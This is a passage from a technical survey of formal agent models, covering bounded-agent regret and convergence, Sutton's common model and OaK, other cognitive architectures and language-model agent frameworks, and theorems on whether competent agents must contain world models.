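Here n is the number of situational states and m the number of actions. The distortion, D, is the largest difference in what the same action is worth, under the best possible play, after two histories that leave the agent in the same situational state. This maximum is taken over all sufficiently long planning horizons. τ is the averaging time of the best policy that uses only the situational state. It is the smallest number for which that policy's expected average reward over any T steps is within τ/T of its long-run average. If τ is 100, the expected average over 1,000 steps is within 0.1 of the long-run average.

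The formula does not include the size of the environment because the agent never estimates anything about individual environment states. It has nm estimates to get right, even if the environment has infinitely many hidden states. Hidden states affect the bound only if they make the same situational state worth different amounts, which raises D, or make rewards slow to average out, which raises τ. Earlier bounds used the number of environment states or the time needed to evaluate an optimal policy, either of which can be infinite in a complex environment.

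After division by T, every term except 4D shrinks towards zero as T grows, so the agent loses at most 4D per step in the long run. In some environments, every policy restricted to the same situational states loses at least D per step, so the guarantee is within a factor of four of the best possible there. The complexity of the environment can still add to this loss, but only through distinctions that matter for reward and that the agent's state fails to make.

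As a prediction, the bound is very weak. Even with two situational states, two actions and no distortion, the first term alone exceeds the largest possible loss until about 4 × 10¹⁶ steps. The service station has a more basic problem. When a customer is present, the agent's single bit is the same whether the last dozen services were quick or the last one was slow. Repairing the reputation takes a dozen quick services at roughly one arrival every ten steps, which costs about $50 in lost profit. A bound of four times that much per step guarantees nothing, though the agent did well in simulation. Dong and colleagues acknowledge that such bounds do not predict performance accurately, and they used smoother learning schedules in the successful simulation than in the theorem. The list of quantities that the bound depends on is more useful than its numerical value.

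### When has a bounded agent converged?

In an MDP, a learner has converged when its choices in each environment state stop changing. This definition doesn't work if the model has no environment states, so Abel and colleagues propose two replacements.

The first is about behaviour. An agent's minimal size at time t is the number of states in the smallest agent that would behave identically from then on, whatever could still happen in this environment. This size never rises, because there is less future behaviour to reproduce as time passes, and it can't fall below 1, so it must settle at some limiting size. The agent has then converged in behaviour. In a bandit problem, an agent that settles on fixed probabilities for the levers has a limiting size of 1. In an MDP, an agent that settles on a fixed rule from the latest observation to an action has a limiting size no larger than the number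 of observations.

A limiting size always exists, so every bounded agent's behaviour eventually converges, even if it never appears to settle. If the room keeps getting too hot and too cold, the thermostat with two thresholds has converged from the start, although it never stops learning relative to the basis "always heat" and "never heat". The informative facts are how long convergence takes and how many states remain.

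For the second definition, Abel and colleagues compare the performance an agent can expect on different visits to the same agent state. The distortion at time t is the largest gap between two such visits, both at or after t. It resembles the distortion used by Dong and colleagues, but concerns the agent's own performance instead of the best possible performance. It can never rise either, so it too has a limit. If that limit is zero, the agent's performance changes only when its state does. The comparison is possible because a bounded agent must eventually return to one of its states. It can't be made for a bare agent function, because histories only get longer and so never repeat.

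Abel and colleagues prove that the two kinds of convergence can happen at different times. In an example adapted from theirs, an agent alternates between two actions for ten steps and then repeats one action forever, in an environment where the reward is always zero. Its minimal size falls from 11 to 1 over those ten steps, while its distortion is zero throughout. In the reverse case, an agent with one state always does the same thing, in an environment that starts giving rewards only after ten steps. Its expected reward has not converged at the start, even though its behaviour has.

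They also state that in an MDP, an agent that settles on a fixed rule from observations to actions has zero distortion in the limit. This seems too strong. A recycling robot that always searches follows such a rule and needs only one state. Its expected return was 14.4 with a high battery and 11.3 with a low one, but its agent state is the same in both cases, so its distortion stays at about 3.1. The missing condition appears in another of their results, that distortion in an MDP is zero at all times if the agent's state always records the latest observation.

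The classical proof that Q-learning converges in an MDP does not cover agents with finite memory. It requires step sizes that shrink towards zero, but an agent with finitely many states can use only finitely many step sizes. Abel and colleagues leave open whether some bounded version converges in the classical sense. Dong and colleagues' theorem does not resolve this, because its agent stores the time and its visit counts, which grow without limit.

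### Are internal states extraneous?

If one state machine can produce a behaviour, so can infinitely many others. Someone watching only the interface couldn't tell them apart, so internal states might seem to belong to the modeller's notation rather than to the agent.

An agent's behaviour determines the minimum number of states it needs, which is the size of the canonical agent model, but not how many more it has. For example, a robot that always searches could still be storing every battery reading since January.

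Resource limits determine which behaviours are possible. In Russell and Subramanian's definition, the value of a program depends only on its agent function, so two programs that behave identically are equally good. The machine matters because it cannot implement some functions. We could therefore leave out internal states and model the agent as an agent function, adding a set of feasible functions. This is a fair reformulation, but in practice we specify that set by describing the states or programs that generate it.

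Distortion can't be treated the same way, because it can differ between agents that behave identically. If the robot that always searches gets a second state and uses it to record its battery level, its distortion falls from 3.1 to zero but its behaviour stays the same. The difference matters to an engineer who wants to improve the robot. She can make the two-state robot recharge when its battery is low by changing one entry in its policy, whereas the original would first need more memory.

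A limit on the number of states covers only part of what Russell and Subramanian wanted to limit. Block's conversation machine has finitely many states, so it qualifies as a bounded agent. It needs only about 5,000 bits of changing memory, roughly a short paragraph of text, to keep its place among 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations. Its gigantic table is in the policy and the update rule, which never change and so add no states. A definition that excludes the machine must also limit the program's length or running time.

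## Models that list an agent's internal components

Some researchers have proposed models that divide the agent into named parts, each with its own function, whereas the definition of a bounded agent does not specify any structure for the update rule or the policy.

### Sutton's common model

In *The Quest for a Common Model of the Intelligent Decision Maker*, Sutton (2022) looked for a model of the agent that psychology, artificial intelligence, economics, control theory and neuroscience already share under different names. The decision maker might be an algorithm, a person or a central bank (examples from Amii's *The Alberta Plan is a roadmap to a ‘grand scientific prize’*, 2022), so the model contains nothing specific to any organism, world or application.

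In this model, the agent has the usual interface of actions and observations, and its goal is to maximise total reward. Its four internal components share a subjective state, which is the agent's summary of its experience so far. The state is subjective because it need not match the actual state of the environment.

| Component | Takes in | Gives out | Rough equivalent in control theory |
|---|---|---|---|
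| Perception | last subjective state, last action, new observation | new subjective state | state estimator |
| Reactive policy | subjective state | action | control law |
| Value function | subjective state | expected total of future reward | cost-to-go, with the sign reversed |
| Transition model | subjective state and a possible action | predicted next subjective state | system model |

In the notation for bounded agents, perception is the update rule u and the reactive policy is π. But the subjective state is narrower than the agent state in that definition, because it covers roughly what Lu and colleagues call the situational state. Most of what the agent has learned is stored in the four components.

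The can-collecting robot that lost its battery gauge shows how the parts work together. Its subjective state is the probability that the battery is high. Suppose the robot may recharge at any time but has always searched so far, and its value function correctly predicts what searching forever will earn. The prediction is about 14.4 if the battery is certainly high, 11.3 if it is certainly low, and a weighted average of the two if the robot is uncertain. The robot searched in state 0.80, and it now receives a reward of 2 and observes that it was not rescued.

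1. Perception combines the old state, the search and the observation, and lowers the probability to 0.70.
2. The reactive policy takes the new state and outputs "search" again.
3. The value function rates the new state at 13.42 and the old one at 13.75. The reward plus the discounted new value is 2 + 0.9 × 13.42 = 14.08, which is 0.33 more than the old estimate. The last search went slightly better than expected, so learning makes the policy slightly more inclined to search in state 0.80.
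4. The transition model predicts what would happen if the robot recharged now. It would earn nothing on this step and then have a full battery, which is worth 0.9 × 14.4, or about 12.9. Searching is worth 13.4, so the policy stays as it is.

The fourth step is planning, in which the robot imagines the outcome of an action, judges it with the value function, and changes the policy if the outcome looks better than that of the action the policy would have chosen. After seven searches without a rescue, the probability of a high battery falls to 0.54. Recharging is then worth 12.94 and searching 12.92, so planning changes the policy for that state before the robot has tried recharging there.

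*The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (Sutton, Bowling and Pilarski, 2022), a research programme built around a version of this model, specifies when each component runs. Perception, the policy and the value function must finish within every time step. Planning runs in the background whenever it can and usually takes longer than one step. Meanwhile, the policy may choose an action that gives planning more time, as a chess player puts off a move that commits her until she is sure of it.

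### What the common model admits and omits

Sutton included only components that the disciplines broadly share, not every component that any one of them finds useful. He believes that agents develop abstract ideas largely by setting themselves auxiliary subtasks, but he left subtasks out because too few researchers in other fields agree.

He also acknowledged that the model doesn't explain exploration or curiosity, predicts only reward and the next state, and describes how the policy learns only in general terms. These gaps matter even for the small robot. It could plan in the example above because it already knew what recharging does. A robot that had only ever searched could not have learned this from its own experience, and no component of the common model would make it try recharging.

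The common model is more precise than the property lists of the 1990s, since each component has a definite input and output. It is still less complete than an MDP, whose table, once filled in, determines every probability in the environment. Two engineers could start with the same four functions and build agents that behave differently within a few steps, because the model does not specify how learning and planning change those functions. The four components also do not restrict behaviour by themselves. An engineer could give the thermostat a value function that no other component uses without changing its agent function.

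Sutton meant the model as a "point of departure", a familiar design that researchers can refer to when explaining how a new agent differs. He claimed less for it than a formal standard would need. Sutton and colleagues used the model this way in the same year. Their "base agent" is the common model, changed mainly to allow several policies, each with its own value function.

### Three other architectures

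Laird, Lebiere and Rosenbloom attempted something similar five years earlier in *A Standard Model of the Mind* (2017). They compared three long-running computer models of cognition, ACT-R, Soar and Sigma, and described what they had in common. Their model has perception and motor components, a working memory for the current situation, a declarative memory for facts and a procedural memory for skills. On each cycle, which corresponds to about 50 milliseconds in a person, procedural memory responds to the contents of working memory and selects one act. Longer thought takes many cycles. The model covers only human-like minds. It has no separate value function or transition model, although rewards can adjust how strongly procedural memory favours an act.

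LeCun's position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022) describes an architecture closer to Sutton's. It has a perception module, a short-term memory, a world model, an actor that proposes actions, and a cost module. The cost module has a fixed part, which measures something like discomfort, and a trainable critic, which predicts future discomfort and so serves as a value function. The actor can respond directly to what the agent perceives, or it can search for a sequence of actions with a low predicted cost. A sixth module, the configurator, adjusts the other five for the task at hand. LeCun left open how the configurator would learn to break a complicated task into subgoals. Sutton's later work addresses a similar problem.

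That work is the OaK architecture, short for "Options and Knowledge". Sutton and colleagues had already made it the eleventh of their twelve steps in 2022, and Amii's *The OaK Architecture* (2025) gives Sutton's summary of the current version. OaK keeps the four components and adds three features:

- Every component keeps learning for as long as the agent runs.
- Every learned weight has its own step size, which the agent also learns to adjust.
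- The agent keeps creating new abstractions, in a progression of five stages.

Suppose the robot first constructs a new feature of its state that is high when it is docked at its base. Second, it sets itself the subtask of reaching a state where the feature is high, while still counting the ordinary rewards on the way. Third, it learns an option, which is a policy for getting there and a condition for stopping. Fourth, it learns a model of the option, which predicts the state where the robot will arrive and the reward it will collect on the way. Finally, it plans with that model, so docking can be a single step in a plan instead of several hundred wheel movements. If a model never proves useful in planning, the agent should eventually delete it, along with its option and subtask, and try another feature.

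OaK therefore includes the self-set subtasks that Sutton kept out of the common model. The evidence for it is still thin. *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested the later stages in small grids of rooms and found that subtasks that count ordinary rewards were better for planning than the alternatives. However, the experiments ran the stages one after another, while OaK needs them to run at once. Sutton also thinks the learning methods OaK depends on do not exist yet. When he announced his company, Oak Lab, he called current deep learning "weak and inefficient" and said it needed fundamentally new ideas, according to BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab*.

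### Two models for agents built on language models

Foster starts from software in which a language model repeatedly calls tools and reads the results. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, defines an agent by four elements (G, Π, M, E):

- G is a goal specification, which may be incomplete and may change.
- Π is a policy generator, which works out courses of action while the agent runs.
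- M is memory that persists from one interaction to the next.
- E is an environment interface, meaning the available actions and observations.

The important element is Π. A Kubernetes operator is a program that monitors a group of servers and applies known corrections when they drift from a desired state, much as a thermostat does for a room. Foster does not count it as an agent because its developer fixed the policy in advance. Foster also excludes a language model without memory and a robot that follows a preset path.

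This distinction is hard to make from outside. Foster concedes that a language model is a fixed function after training, so a policy generator with a memory still implements one agent function, as the thermostat does. The two differ in how much their designers specified for the particular task, which Foster treats as a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generators.

Foster calls the four elements a "conceptual decomposition" and does not claim to offer a formal model. The definition does not specify exactly what Π takes as input, how to represent histories, or what it means to satisfy a goal. Foster also excludes authority, such as whether an agent that can spend money has permission to do so, because authority is a relationship between the agent and whoever it acts for.

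*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) surveys the same kind of software and describes an agent by five operations: perception, state maintenance, reasoning and decision-making, action, and adaptation to feedback. The goal and the environment set the conditions for a particular run, so they are not parts of the agent.

The survey then describes the same systems in a second way, dividing an agent built on a language model into the model and a harness, the surrounding software that lets the model observe, act and keep records. The harness has six components, which don't match the five operations one to one. For example, in a program that repairs code, "state maintenance" might involve the conversation so far, saved files, checkpoints and the software that decides which of these the language model sees next.

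Guo and colleagues present the second description as an account of how people build such agents, not as a replacement for the first. They say their goal is to explain where the limits on performance come from, not to introduce another taxonomy of components, and they point to systems that performed better after a change to the harness alone.

| Model | Sensing and memory | Choosing actions | Evaluation | Prediction | Goal | Other parts |
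|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sutton's common model | perception, subjective state | reactive policy | value function | transition model | reward from outside | none |
| OaK | perception, with new features | main policy, options | several value functions | models of actions and options | outside reward, self-set subtasks | removal of parts that prove useless |
| Standard model of the mind | perception, working and declarative memory | procedural memory, motor component | no separate part | no separate part | no separate part | none |
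| LeCun's architecture | perception, short-term memory | actor | critic | world model | fixed cost inside the agent | configurator |
| Foster | memory | policy generator | no separate part | no separate part | goal specification inside the agent | environment interface |
| Guo and colleagues | perception, state maintenance | reasoning and decision-making, action | no separate part | no separate part | set for each run, outside the agent | adaptation to feedback |

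All six models include a way to take in and retain information and a way to choose actions. Only half have a separate part for evaluation or prediction. The models also differ in whether they place the goal inside the agent, which is a separate question from whether a single reward number could express every goal.

### Does agreement make a component essential?

A reasonable argument for Sutton's rule is that if fields with different subjects and methods arrive at the same parts, deciding well over time may require those parts. The value function has the best support of this kind. Sutton cites a 1997 paper by Schultz, Dayan and Montague, who related the activity of dopamine neurons to an error signal like the 0.33 in the robot's third step. The neurons respond strongly when a reward is better than expected and fall quiet when an expected reward does not arrive. A match between an algorithm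 and recordings from neurons is much better evidence than similar vocabulary in two fields.

But the fields have influenced each other, which may explain some of their agreement. Reinforcement learning took many of its ideas from the psychology of animal learning, and neuroscientists then took their account of dopamine from reinforcement learning.

Systems can also share a label for a component but disagree about how it works. Bello and Bringsjord raise this objection to the 2017 model in *Two Problems Afflicting the Search for a Standard Model of the Mind*. Both ACT-R and Soar have a working memory, but each buffer in ACT-R holds one item at a time, while Soar's working memory has no limit. Bello and Bringsjord argue that only a rigorous demonstration can establish that the systems have converged, and that matching the boxes and arrows in two diagrams is not enough. Sutton's model is less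 open to this objection because it defines each component by its input and output. A rat's map of a maze and a central bank's forecasting model can both be transition models even if they work quite differently. But agreement on such a general description tells us little about how to build the component.

The rule also depends on how far each field has progressed. USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *2017 Symposium*, the announcement of a meeting about the standard model of the mind, explains that a missing component often marks an area where researchers still need a consensus, not one they agree is unimportant. Bello and Bringsjord doubt that researchers apply even this standard evenly. They argue that if a lack of consensus is a reason to leave out consciousness, it should also count against working memory, whose nature psychologists still dispute.

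Different groups have also reached different results. The common model has a value function and a transition model, while the standard model of the mind has two kinds of long-term memory, even though both draw on psychology, neuroscience and artificial intelligence. *Towards a Comprehensive Standard Model of Human-like Minds* (2017) proposed a dozen elements, but warned that researchers have not agreed on how much detail to use when counting them. Guo and colleagues, for example, described the same software once as having five operations and once as having a language model and six harness components.

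Agreement on a component is therefore a good reason to include it in a shared reference model, where familiarity helps, but only weak evidence that agents need it. Sutton and colleagues come close to saying this about their own plan when they note that nobody can build a complete system before the core abilities exist, or know which core abilities it needs until someone has built one.

Agents that lack a component provide a more direct test. In the common model, the action at each step comes from perception and the reactive policy alone, and Sutton and colleagues say that these two can serve as a "minimal agent". If an engineer switched off learning and planning and deleted the value function and the transition model, the robot would act exactly as before but stop improving. So neither the value function nor the transition model is required by definition, and the case for including each has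 to rest on how agents improve.

In a set of lecture slides, Sutton claims that all efficient methods for solving decision problems with many steps learn or compute a value function along the way. A less efficient method can work without one if the problem is small. The robot that can read its battery gauge has two actions when the battery is high and three when it is low, so it has six fixed policies. An engineer could try each for a month and keep the best, without estimating the value of any state. With 30 states and two actions in each, she would have more than a billion policies to try. A value function avoids this search because it lets the agent improve its choice in one state at a time.

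An agent can also avoid the search without a value function. Sutton and Barto's textbook describes REINFORCE, a method that waits until the end of a run and then makes each action the agent took more likely, in proportion to the return that followed it. Returns vary a lot between runs, so learning can be slow, and the textbook recommends adding an estimated value function to help. On this evidence, an agent can learn to act well without a value function.

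Model-free agents similarly test whether a standard model should include a transition model. Under the right conditions, Q-learning finds the best policy in an MDP without one. The can-collecting robot's table of estimates, for example, doesn't record how often searching drains the battery. *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* (2025) describes reactive robots that keep even less information, with no history and no model of the world. They respond to their current perception with if-then rules, arranged in layers for avoiding obstacles, wandering and seeking goals. They cope well with fast-changing surroundings but struggle with tasks that need a long-term strategy.

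The argument for a transition model is again about speed. Sutton and colleagues hold that agents must plan with a learned model to adapt quickly. Suppose a robot has to be rescued whenever its battery runs flat, and the reward for this changes from −3 to −10. Once a robot with a model has learned the new figure, it can work out the consequences for every state by planning. A Q-learning robot with a step size of 0.1 moves one estimate only a tenth of the way to its target each time it tries the action, so it has to run flat many times before its behaviour changes. Some recent proofs suggest that sufficiently competent agents contain a world model even when nobody designed one in, so a competent agent may not be able to do without one even if it has enough time.

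## Does competence require a world model?

A Q-learning robot can master one task without a transition model, but it is harder to say whether it could master many tasks without one. Several theorems are meant to answer this question. Their premise is that an agent performs well, and their conclusion is that it must have a world model, meaning information from which someone could predict how the environment responds to actions. If this reasoning holds, a competent agent has a world model even if its designer never put one in.

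### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby (1970), in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*, made the best-known early attempt to show that competence requires a world model. They wrote that their theorem made model-making compulsory, rather than optional, for designers of regulators. They also concluded that the brain, so far as it is a successful and efficient regulator for survival, must learn by forming models of its environment.

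In their setup, a system is in some state, a regulator takes an action, and the state and action determine an outcome. The regulator succeeds if it makes the entropy of the outcomes as low as possible. Entropy measures how spread out the outcomes are. It is 0 if the outcome is always the same, 1 bit if two outcomes are equally likely, and about 0.47 bits if one of the two occurs 90% of the time.

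The proof first shows that an optimal regulator produces a single outcome for each state of the system. If a regulator sometimes turned the heating on and sometimes left it off on cold days, with different outcomes, it could lower the entropy by favouring whichever outcome is already more common overall. The proof then shows that the simplest optimal regulator always takes the same action in a given state, because choosing at random among actions with the same outcome adds unnecessary complexity. Its action is therefore a function of the system's state, such as "on" when it is cold and "off" when it is mild. Conant and Ashby call a regulator with this property a model of the system.

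A function can be constant, however. If the heating alone determines the outcome, a regulator that never turns it on has an entropy of zero and counts as a model of the weather. Thobani (2024), in *A Triviality Worry for the Internal Model Principle*, objects that this definition is far too permissive because it covers systems that use no internal model. The proof also allows the regulator's action to depend directly on the system's true state, so the regulator never has to infer that state from evidence. Conant and Ashby also admitted that some optimal regulators are not models because they are needlessly complex, which makes the "every" in their title too strong. *A Generalization of the Good Regulator Theorem* later allowed some randomness in how the outcome depends on the system and the regulator, but this does not make the definition of a model stricter.

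### Wentworth's repair

Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, tried to prove the claim in the original paper's title, that every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. He first changed the criterion for a good regulator from low entropy to high expected utility. A commenter illustrated why this matters with a town whose streets tend to fill with garbage. A regulator that does nothing lets the garbage pile up, but because that outcome is very predictable, the regulator counts as good under the entropy criterion.

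Wentworth then gave the regulator only evidence about the system. An optimal regulator with no needless variation acts as if it had worked out the probability of each system state and then ignored the original evidence. But it may not actually compute those probabilities, so Wentworth added a memory to draw conclusions about the regulator's internals. The regulator receives some evidence, stores part of it, later learns which problem it faces, and only then acts.

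Suppose the can-collecting robot without a battery gauge searches for a while, and an engineer then offers it a bet that pays 1 if the battery is high. The robot should accept if the price is below its probability of a high battery. If the price is always 0.54, the robot needs to store only one bit, recording whether its probability is above 0.54. One bit is not enough if the price could be anything between 0 and 1. A robot with a probability of 0.70 should accept a price of 0.65, while one with a probability of 0.63 should refuse it, so the two need different memories. Any two different probabilities require different memories for the same reason.

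Wentworth's theorem has four conditions:

- The regulator makes optimal decisions.
- Information arrives in at least two stages, and the regulator has to carry some of it forward.
- The regulator stores as little information as optimal decisions allow.
- The later information can pose enough different problems that any two different sets of probabilities call for different choices in at least one of them.

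The memory must then be equivalent to the Bayesian posterior, the probability of each system state given the evidence, in the sense that each can be calculated from the other. The third condition matters because without it, a robot could store a log of everything it had observed and bet just as well. Good performance ensures that the memory contains enough information to calculate the posterior, as this log does, but only a penalty on memory use ensures that it contains nothing else.

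### Agents that adapt to a changed environment

In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) ask what an agent must know to cope with changes in its environment without retraining. They describe the environment as a causal Bayesian network, a diagram with arrows from causes to effects and a probability for each variable given its causes. An intervention changes a variable from outside, for example by fixing its value. The agent is told what has changed, and its regret is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible policy.

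Their proof shows how to recover the network from the points at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose an agent earns 1 for correctly predicting whether a machine will fail. An experimenter announces that she will force a failure with probability q and otherwise leave the machine alone. If the machine fails by itself with probability p, the total probability of failure is q + (1 − q)p, and an optimal agent starts predicting failure when this reaches one half. If the agent switches at q = 0.375, p must be 0.2. The experimenter can then force the machine to overheat and repeat the test. If the agent now switches at q = 0.17, overheating raises the probability of failure to about 0.4. If overheating were only a symptom of failure, forcing it would not move the switching point.

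Richens and Everitt prove that for almost all decision tasks of the kind they consider, an agent's optimal choices under every mixture of such interventions are enough to recover the whole causal network that determines utility, including variables the agent never observes. The exceptions are finely tuned cases in which a variable affects the outcome but never its expected utility. If the agent is slightly worse than optimal, one can still recover an approximate network. Its errors grow in proportion to the regret, and it may omit weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

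The range of changes is very demanding, because the agent must cope with interventions on every variable in the environment. The theorem also covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as classifying an image or assessing a patient's risk. It excludes the ordinary case in which an action changes the next state. Richens and Everitt expect the result to extend to that case, because they made the assumption mainly to simplify their proofs.

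### Agents that pursue many goals

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) return to an agent that interacts with its environment, and vary its goals instead of its environment. They assume an MDP with no reward, finitely many states and at least two actions. The agent observes the state, the transition probabilities never change, and some sequence of actions can lead from any state to any other. The recycling robot with a working battery gauge meets these conditions.

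The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or to take a certain action in that state. Each specifies whether this must happen now, at the next step or eventually. These goals can be combined into sequences, such as cleaning the kitchen and then returning to the charger, and into alternatives, where achieving any one of several sequences is enough. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The agent is a deterministic function from a history and a goal to an action, whereas an ordinary agent function takes only a history.

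The agent's failure rate δ limits how far it can fall short. For every goal up to depth n, it must satisfy

P(success) ≥ (1 − δ) × (highest possible P(success))

If δ is 0.2 and the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40% of the time.

The recovery procedure gives the agent a choice between two incompatible forecasts. Suppose someone wants to know how often a search drains the robot's full battery, which in the earlier table was 20% of the time. She gives the robot a goal that it can achieve in either of two ways:

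- It waits first, then makes 100 searches from a full battery, of which at most k leave the battery low.
- It searches first, then makes 100 further searches from a full battery, of which more than k leave the battery low.

The robot can recharge between searches, and its first action commits it to one of the two ways. With k = 19, the first way, which starts with waiting, has a 46% chance of success, and the second, which starts with searching, has 54%. With k = 20, the chances are 56% and 44%. An optimal robot therefore searches first for every k up to 19 and waits first from 20 onwards. Dividing the switching point, 20, by 100 gives the right probability, 0.2. A robot with a failure rate of 0.2 might switch at k = 19, because 46% is more than 0.8 × 54%, and the estimate would then be 0.19. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete transition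 model.

Write p for the true probability and p̂ for the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that, for n greater than 1,

|p̂ − p| ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The 100 searches make a goal of depth 201, because each search involves two sub-goals and the first action adds one. With p = 0.2 and δ = 0.2, the error is at most √(0.32 / 160), or about 0.045. If δ were 0.9, the bound would be about 0.13, but goals of depth 1,601 would bring it back to 0.045. An agent that often fails at very long goals may therefore still have to encode the probabilities accurately. Rare events are an exception. For a transition with probability 0.001, the bound at depth 201 and δ = 0.2 is about 0.0035, which is larger than the probability itself, so the agent's choices may not reveal that the transition is possible.

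The bound does not apply at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove that no similar bound is possible for agents that care only about the next state. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to bring about the state it wants, but not how likely that is. If all actions had the same effects, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were. The agent's choices can still reveal a ranking of actions. If an optimal robot recharges when it wants a full battery next, no other action is more likely to provide one, but this doesn't limit the probability itself.

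Richens and colleagues tested the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action had at most five possible outcomes. They trained ten agents on each of several amounts of random experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps. They then used a simpler version of the procedure, which asks the agent to choose between a run of successes and a run of failures. These are some of the mean errors in the recovered probabilities:

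| Steps of experience | Goals up to depth 10 | Up to depth 50 | Up to depth 600 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.171 | 0.157 | 0.155 |
| 2,000 | 0.111 | 0.077 | 0.072 |
| 10,000 | 0.066 | 0.034 | 0.031 |

Every group of agents failed completely at some goals, so none met the condition for any δ below 1. The procedure still worked when average regret was low. Much of the remaining error probably came from the agents' limited experience. Ten thousand steps allow about 100 tries of each action in each state, and if five outcomes were equally likely, frequencies estimated from 100 tries would be off by about 0.03 on average.

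The agents in this experiment planned with an explicit model they had learned from the data, and the recovery procedure had no access to that model. The experiment therefore shows that the procedure can recover an existing model, but it does not test whether an agent trained without a model acquires one.

### How much do the premises assume?

Giving an agent the goals in the proof is close to asking it for probabilities. If it reliably chooses the better of "at most 19 times in 100" and "more than 19 times in 100", it is not very surprising that the probability can be recovered from its choices. The theorem would be more impressive if everyday tasks also made this possible, and some probably do. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that can either repair a machine itself or look for an engineer, and a good choice depends on how likely each attempt is to succeed. But a few such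 choices would only loosely constrain a few probabilities. Recovering the whole model in the experiment's environment by the proof's method, with 100 tries per transition, would require good choices on about 200,000 goals.

The agent must also commit at the first step, before it can try anything. A robot that started ignorant, experimented for an hour and then did well would fail this test, even though many people would call it competent. Richens and colleagues recall the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that the world is its own best model, so an agent can look at the world instead of consulting a representation of it. The either-or goals rule this out. Richens and colleagues accept that agents will have to learn as they go in domains too complex to model in advance, and the theorem does not show how much such an agent must know at the start.

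*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) weakens two of the other premises by letting the agent choose at random and by requiring its regret to be low only on average over the test goals. The basic step of the argument concerns a single bet, such as a bet between two options that win with probability 0.8 and 0.2. An agent that picks the worse option 10% of the time wins 74% of its bets, which is 7.5% less than the 80% it would win by always picking the better one. Low regret therefore limits how often the agent can bet the wrong way when the odds are clearly unequal.

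Nayebi uses this to derive a bound on the average error of the recovered transition model. One part of the bound shrinks as the number of tries grows, but another part is proportional to the average regret and does not shrink. The weaker premise therefore guarantees less accuracy than the original condition. Under that condition, sufficiently deep goals can make the error as small as one likes for any δ below 1, because the agent is never allowed to fail completely at a goal.

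Nayebi also addresses what an agent must know when it can't observe the full state, a question Richens and colleagues left open. Different hidden dynamics can then produce the same observable behaviour, so one cannot generally recover the transition probabilities. But one can show that the agent's memory must distinguish histories that lead to sufficiently different predictions. Suppose a test succeeds with probability 0.8 after one history and 0.2 after another. An agent with the same memory after both must bet the same way after both, so it wins half its bets on average, while an agent that could tell them apart would win 80%. Any agent whose average regret on these two bets is below 37.5% must therefore store something that separates the histories. The robot at the two identical-looking junctions needs its bit of memory for the same reason.

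Nayebi says explicitly that the conclusion depends on the tests. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make a distinction that none of its goals requires. It seems right to read the earlier results the same way, taking "general" to mean competent across a set of goals that together depend on every transition.

### What model-free learners show

A Q-learning robot with one fixed reward is not a counterexample to these theorems, because it does not take goals as input. The same policy can also be best in very different environments. "Search when high, recharge when low" remains the recycling robot's best policy whether a search never drains a full battery or does so 80% of the time. Someone who knew the rewards could learn more from the robot's table of estimates, but knowing the best policy for one task does not require knowing how often a search drains the battery.

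Richens and colleagues nevertheless conclude that there is "no model-free path" to general agents. This is true if "model-free" means that nobody could work out the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. But in reinforcement learning the term usually describes methods that don't learn or use an explicit transition model, and the theorem does not rule out training a general agent that way. It implies that if the training succeeds, the agent's policy will encode the model anyway. Richens and colleagues think this removes a main reason for preferring model-free methods, avoiding the difficulty of learning a model. A designer might still find it easier to let a model emerge than to build one.

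Researchers have found some evidence of emergent models inside networks. Richens and Everitt discuss a network that learned to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Its internal activity represented the board, and when researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to match, even for positions unlike those in its training data. This is good evidence that training can produce useful internal representations nobody designed. It is weaker evidence that competence at goals produces a transition model, which predicts what each action would do next. The network was trained to predict moves, not to achieve goals, and Richens and colleagues distinguish a transition model from a representation of the current state, such as the position of the pieces.

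The 2024 and 2025 theorems also imply different kinds of model. Suppose overheating and failure tend to occur together at the next step. An agent can plan for any goal if it has a table of how often each combination of the two follows each action, even if the table does not show which causes the other. To cope with an intervention on overheating, however, the agent needs to know the causal direction. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more knowledge than adapting to new goals.

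### Does "contains" mean more than "can be extracted"?

In the 2025 theorem, an agent contains a world model if its policy determines the transition probabilities to within some error. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that this does not show whether the agent uses the model to plan, or what the agent knows in any deeper sense. By this definition, a lookup table like Block's, with an entry for every history and goal, would contain a world model if its entries were good enough. In the terms of Baltieri and colleagues, the result connects two normally separate models, because a sufficiently detailed model of a competent agent's behaviour determines a model of its environment.

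This is still a substantial claim. Many theorems in decision theory show that one can describe any agent with consistent choices as maximising expected utility under some set of beliefs. Those beliefs may be false, and they can fit even an agent that acts at random. Richens and colleagues recover the environment's true probabilities, so an agent can't achieve the required competence without somehow acquiring accurate information about the environment. But "contains" suggests an object inside the agent, so "encodes enough information to reconstruct" would be more accurate.

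In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) use a much weaker notion of a model and prove a theorem that covers every good regulator in their deterministic setting. An observer chooses a set of acceptable combinations of agent state and environment state. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set of starting combinations stays acceptable forever. The observer can then derive a "belief" for each agent state, the set of environment states that can accompany it.

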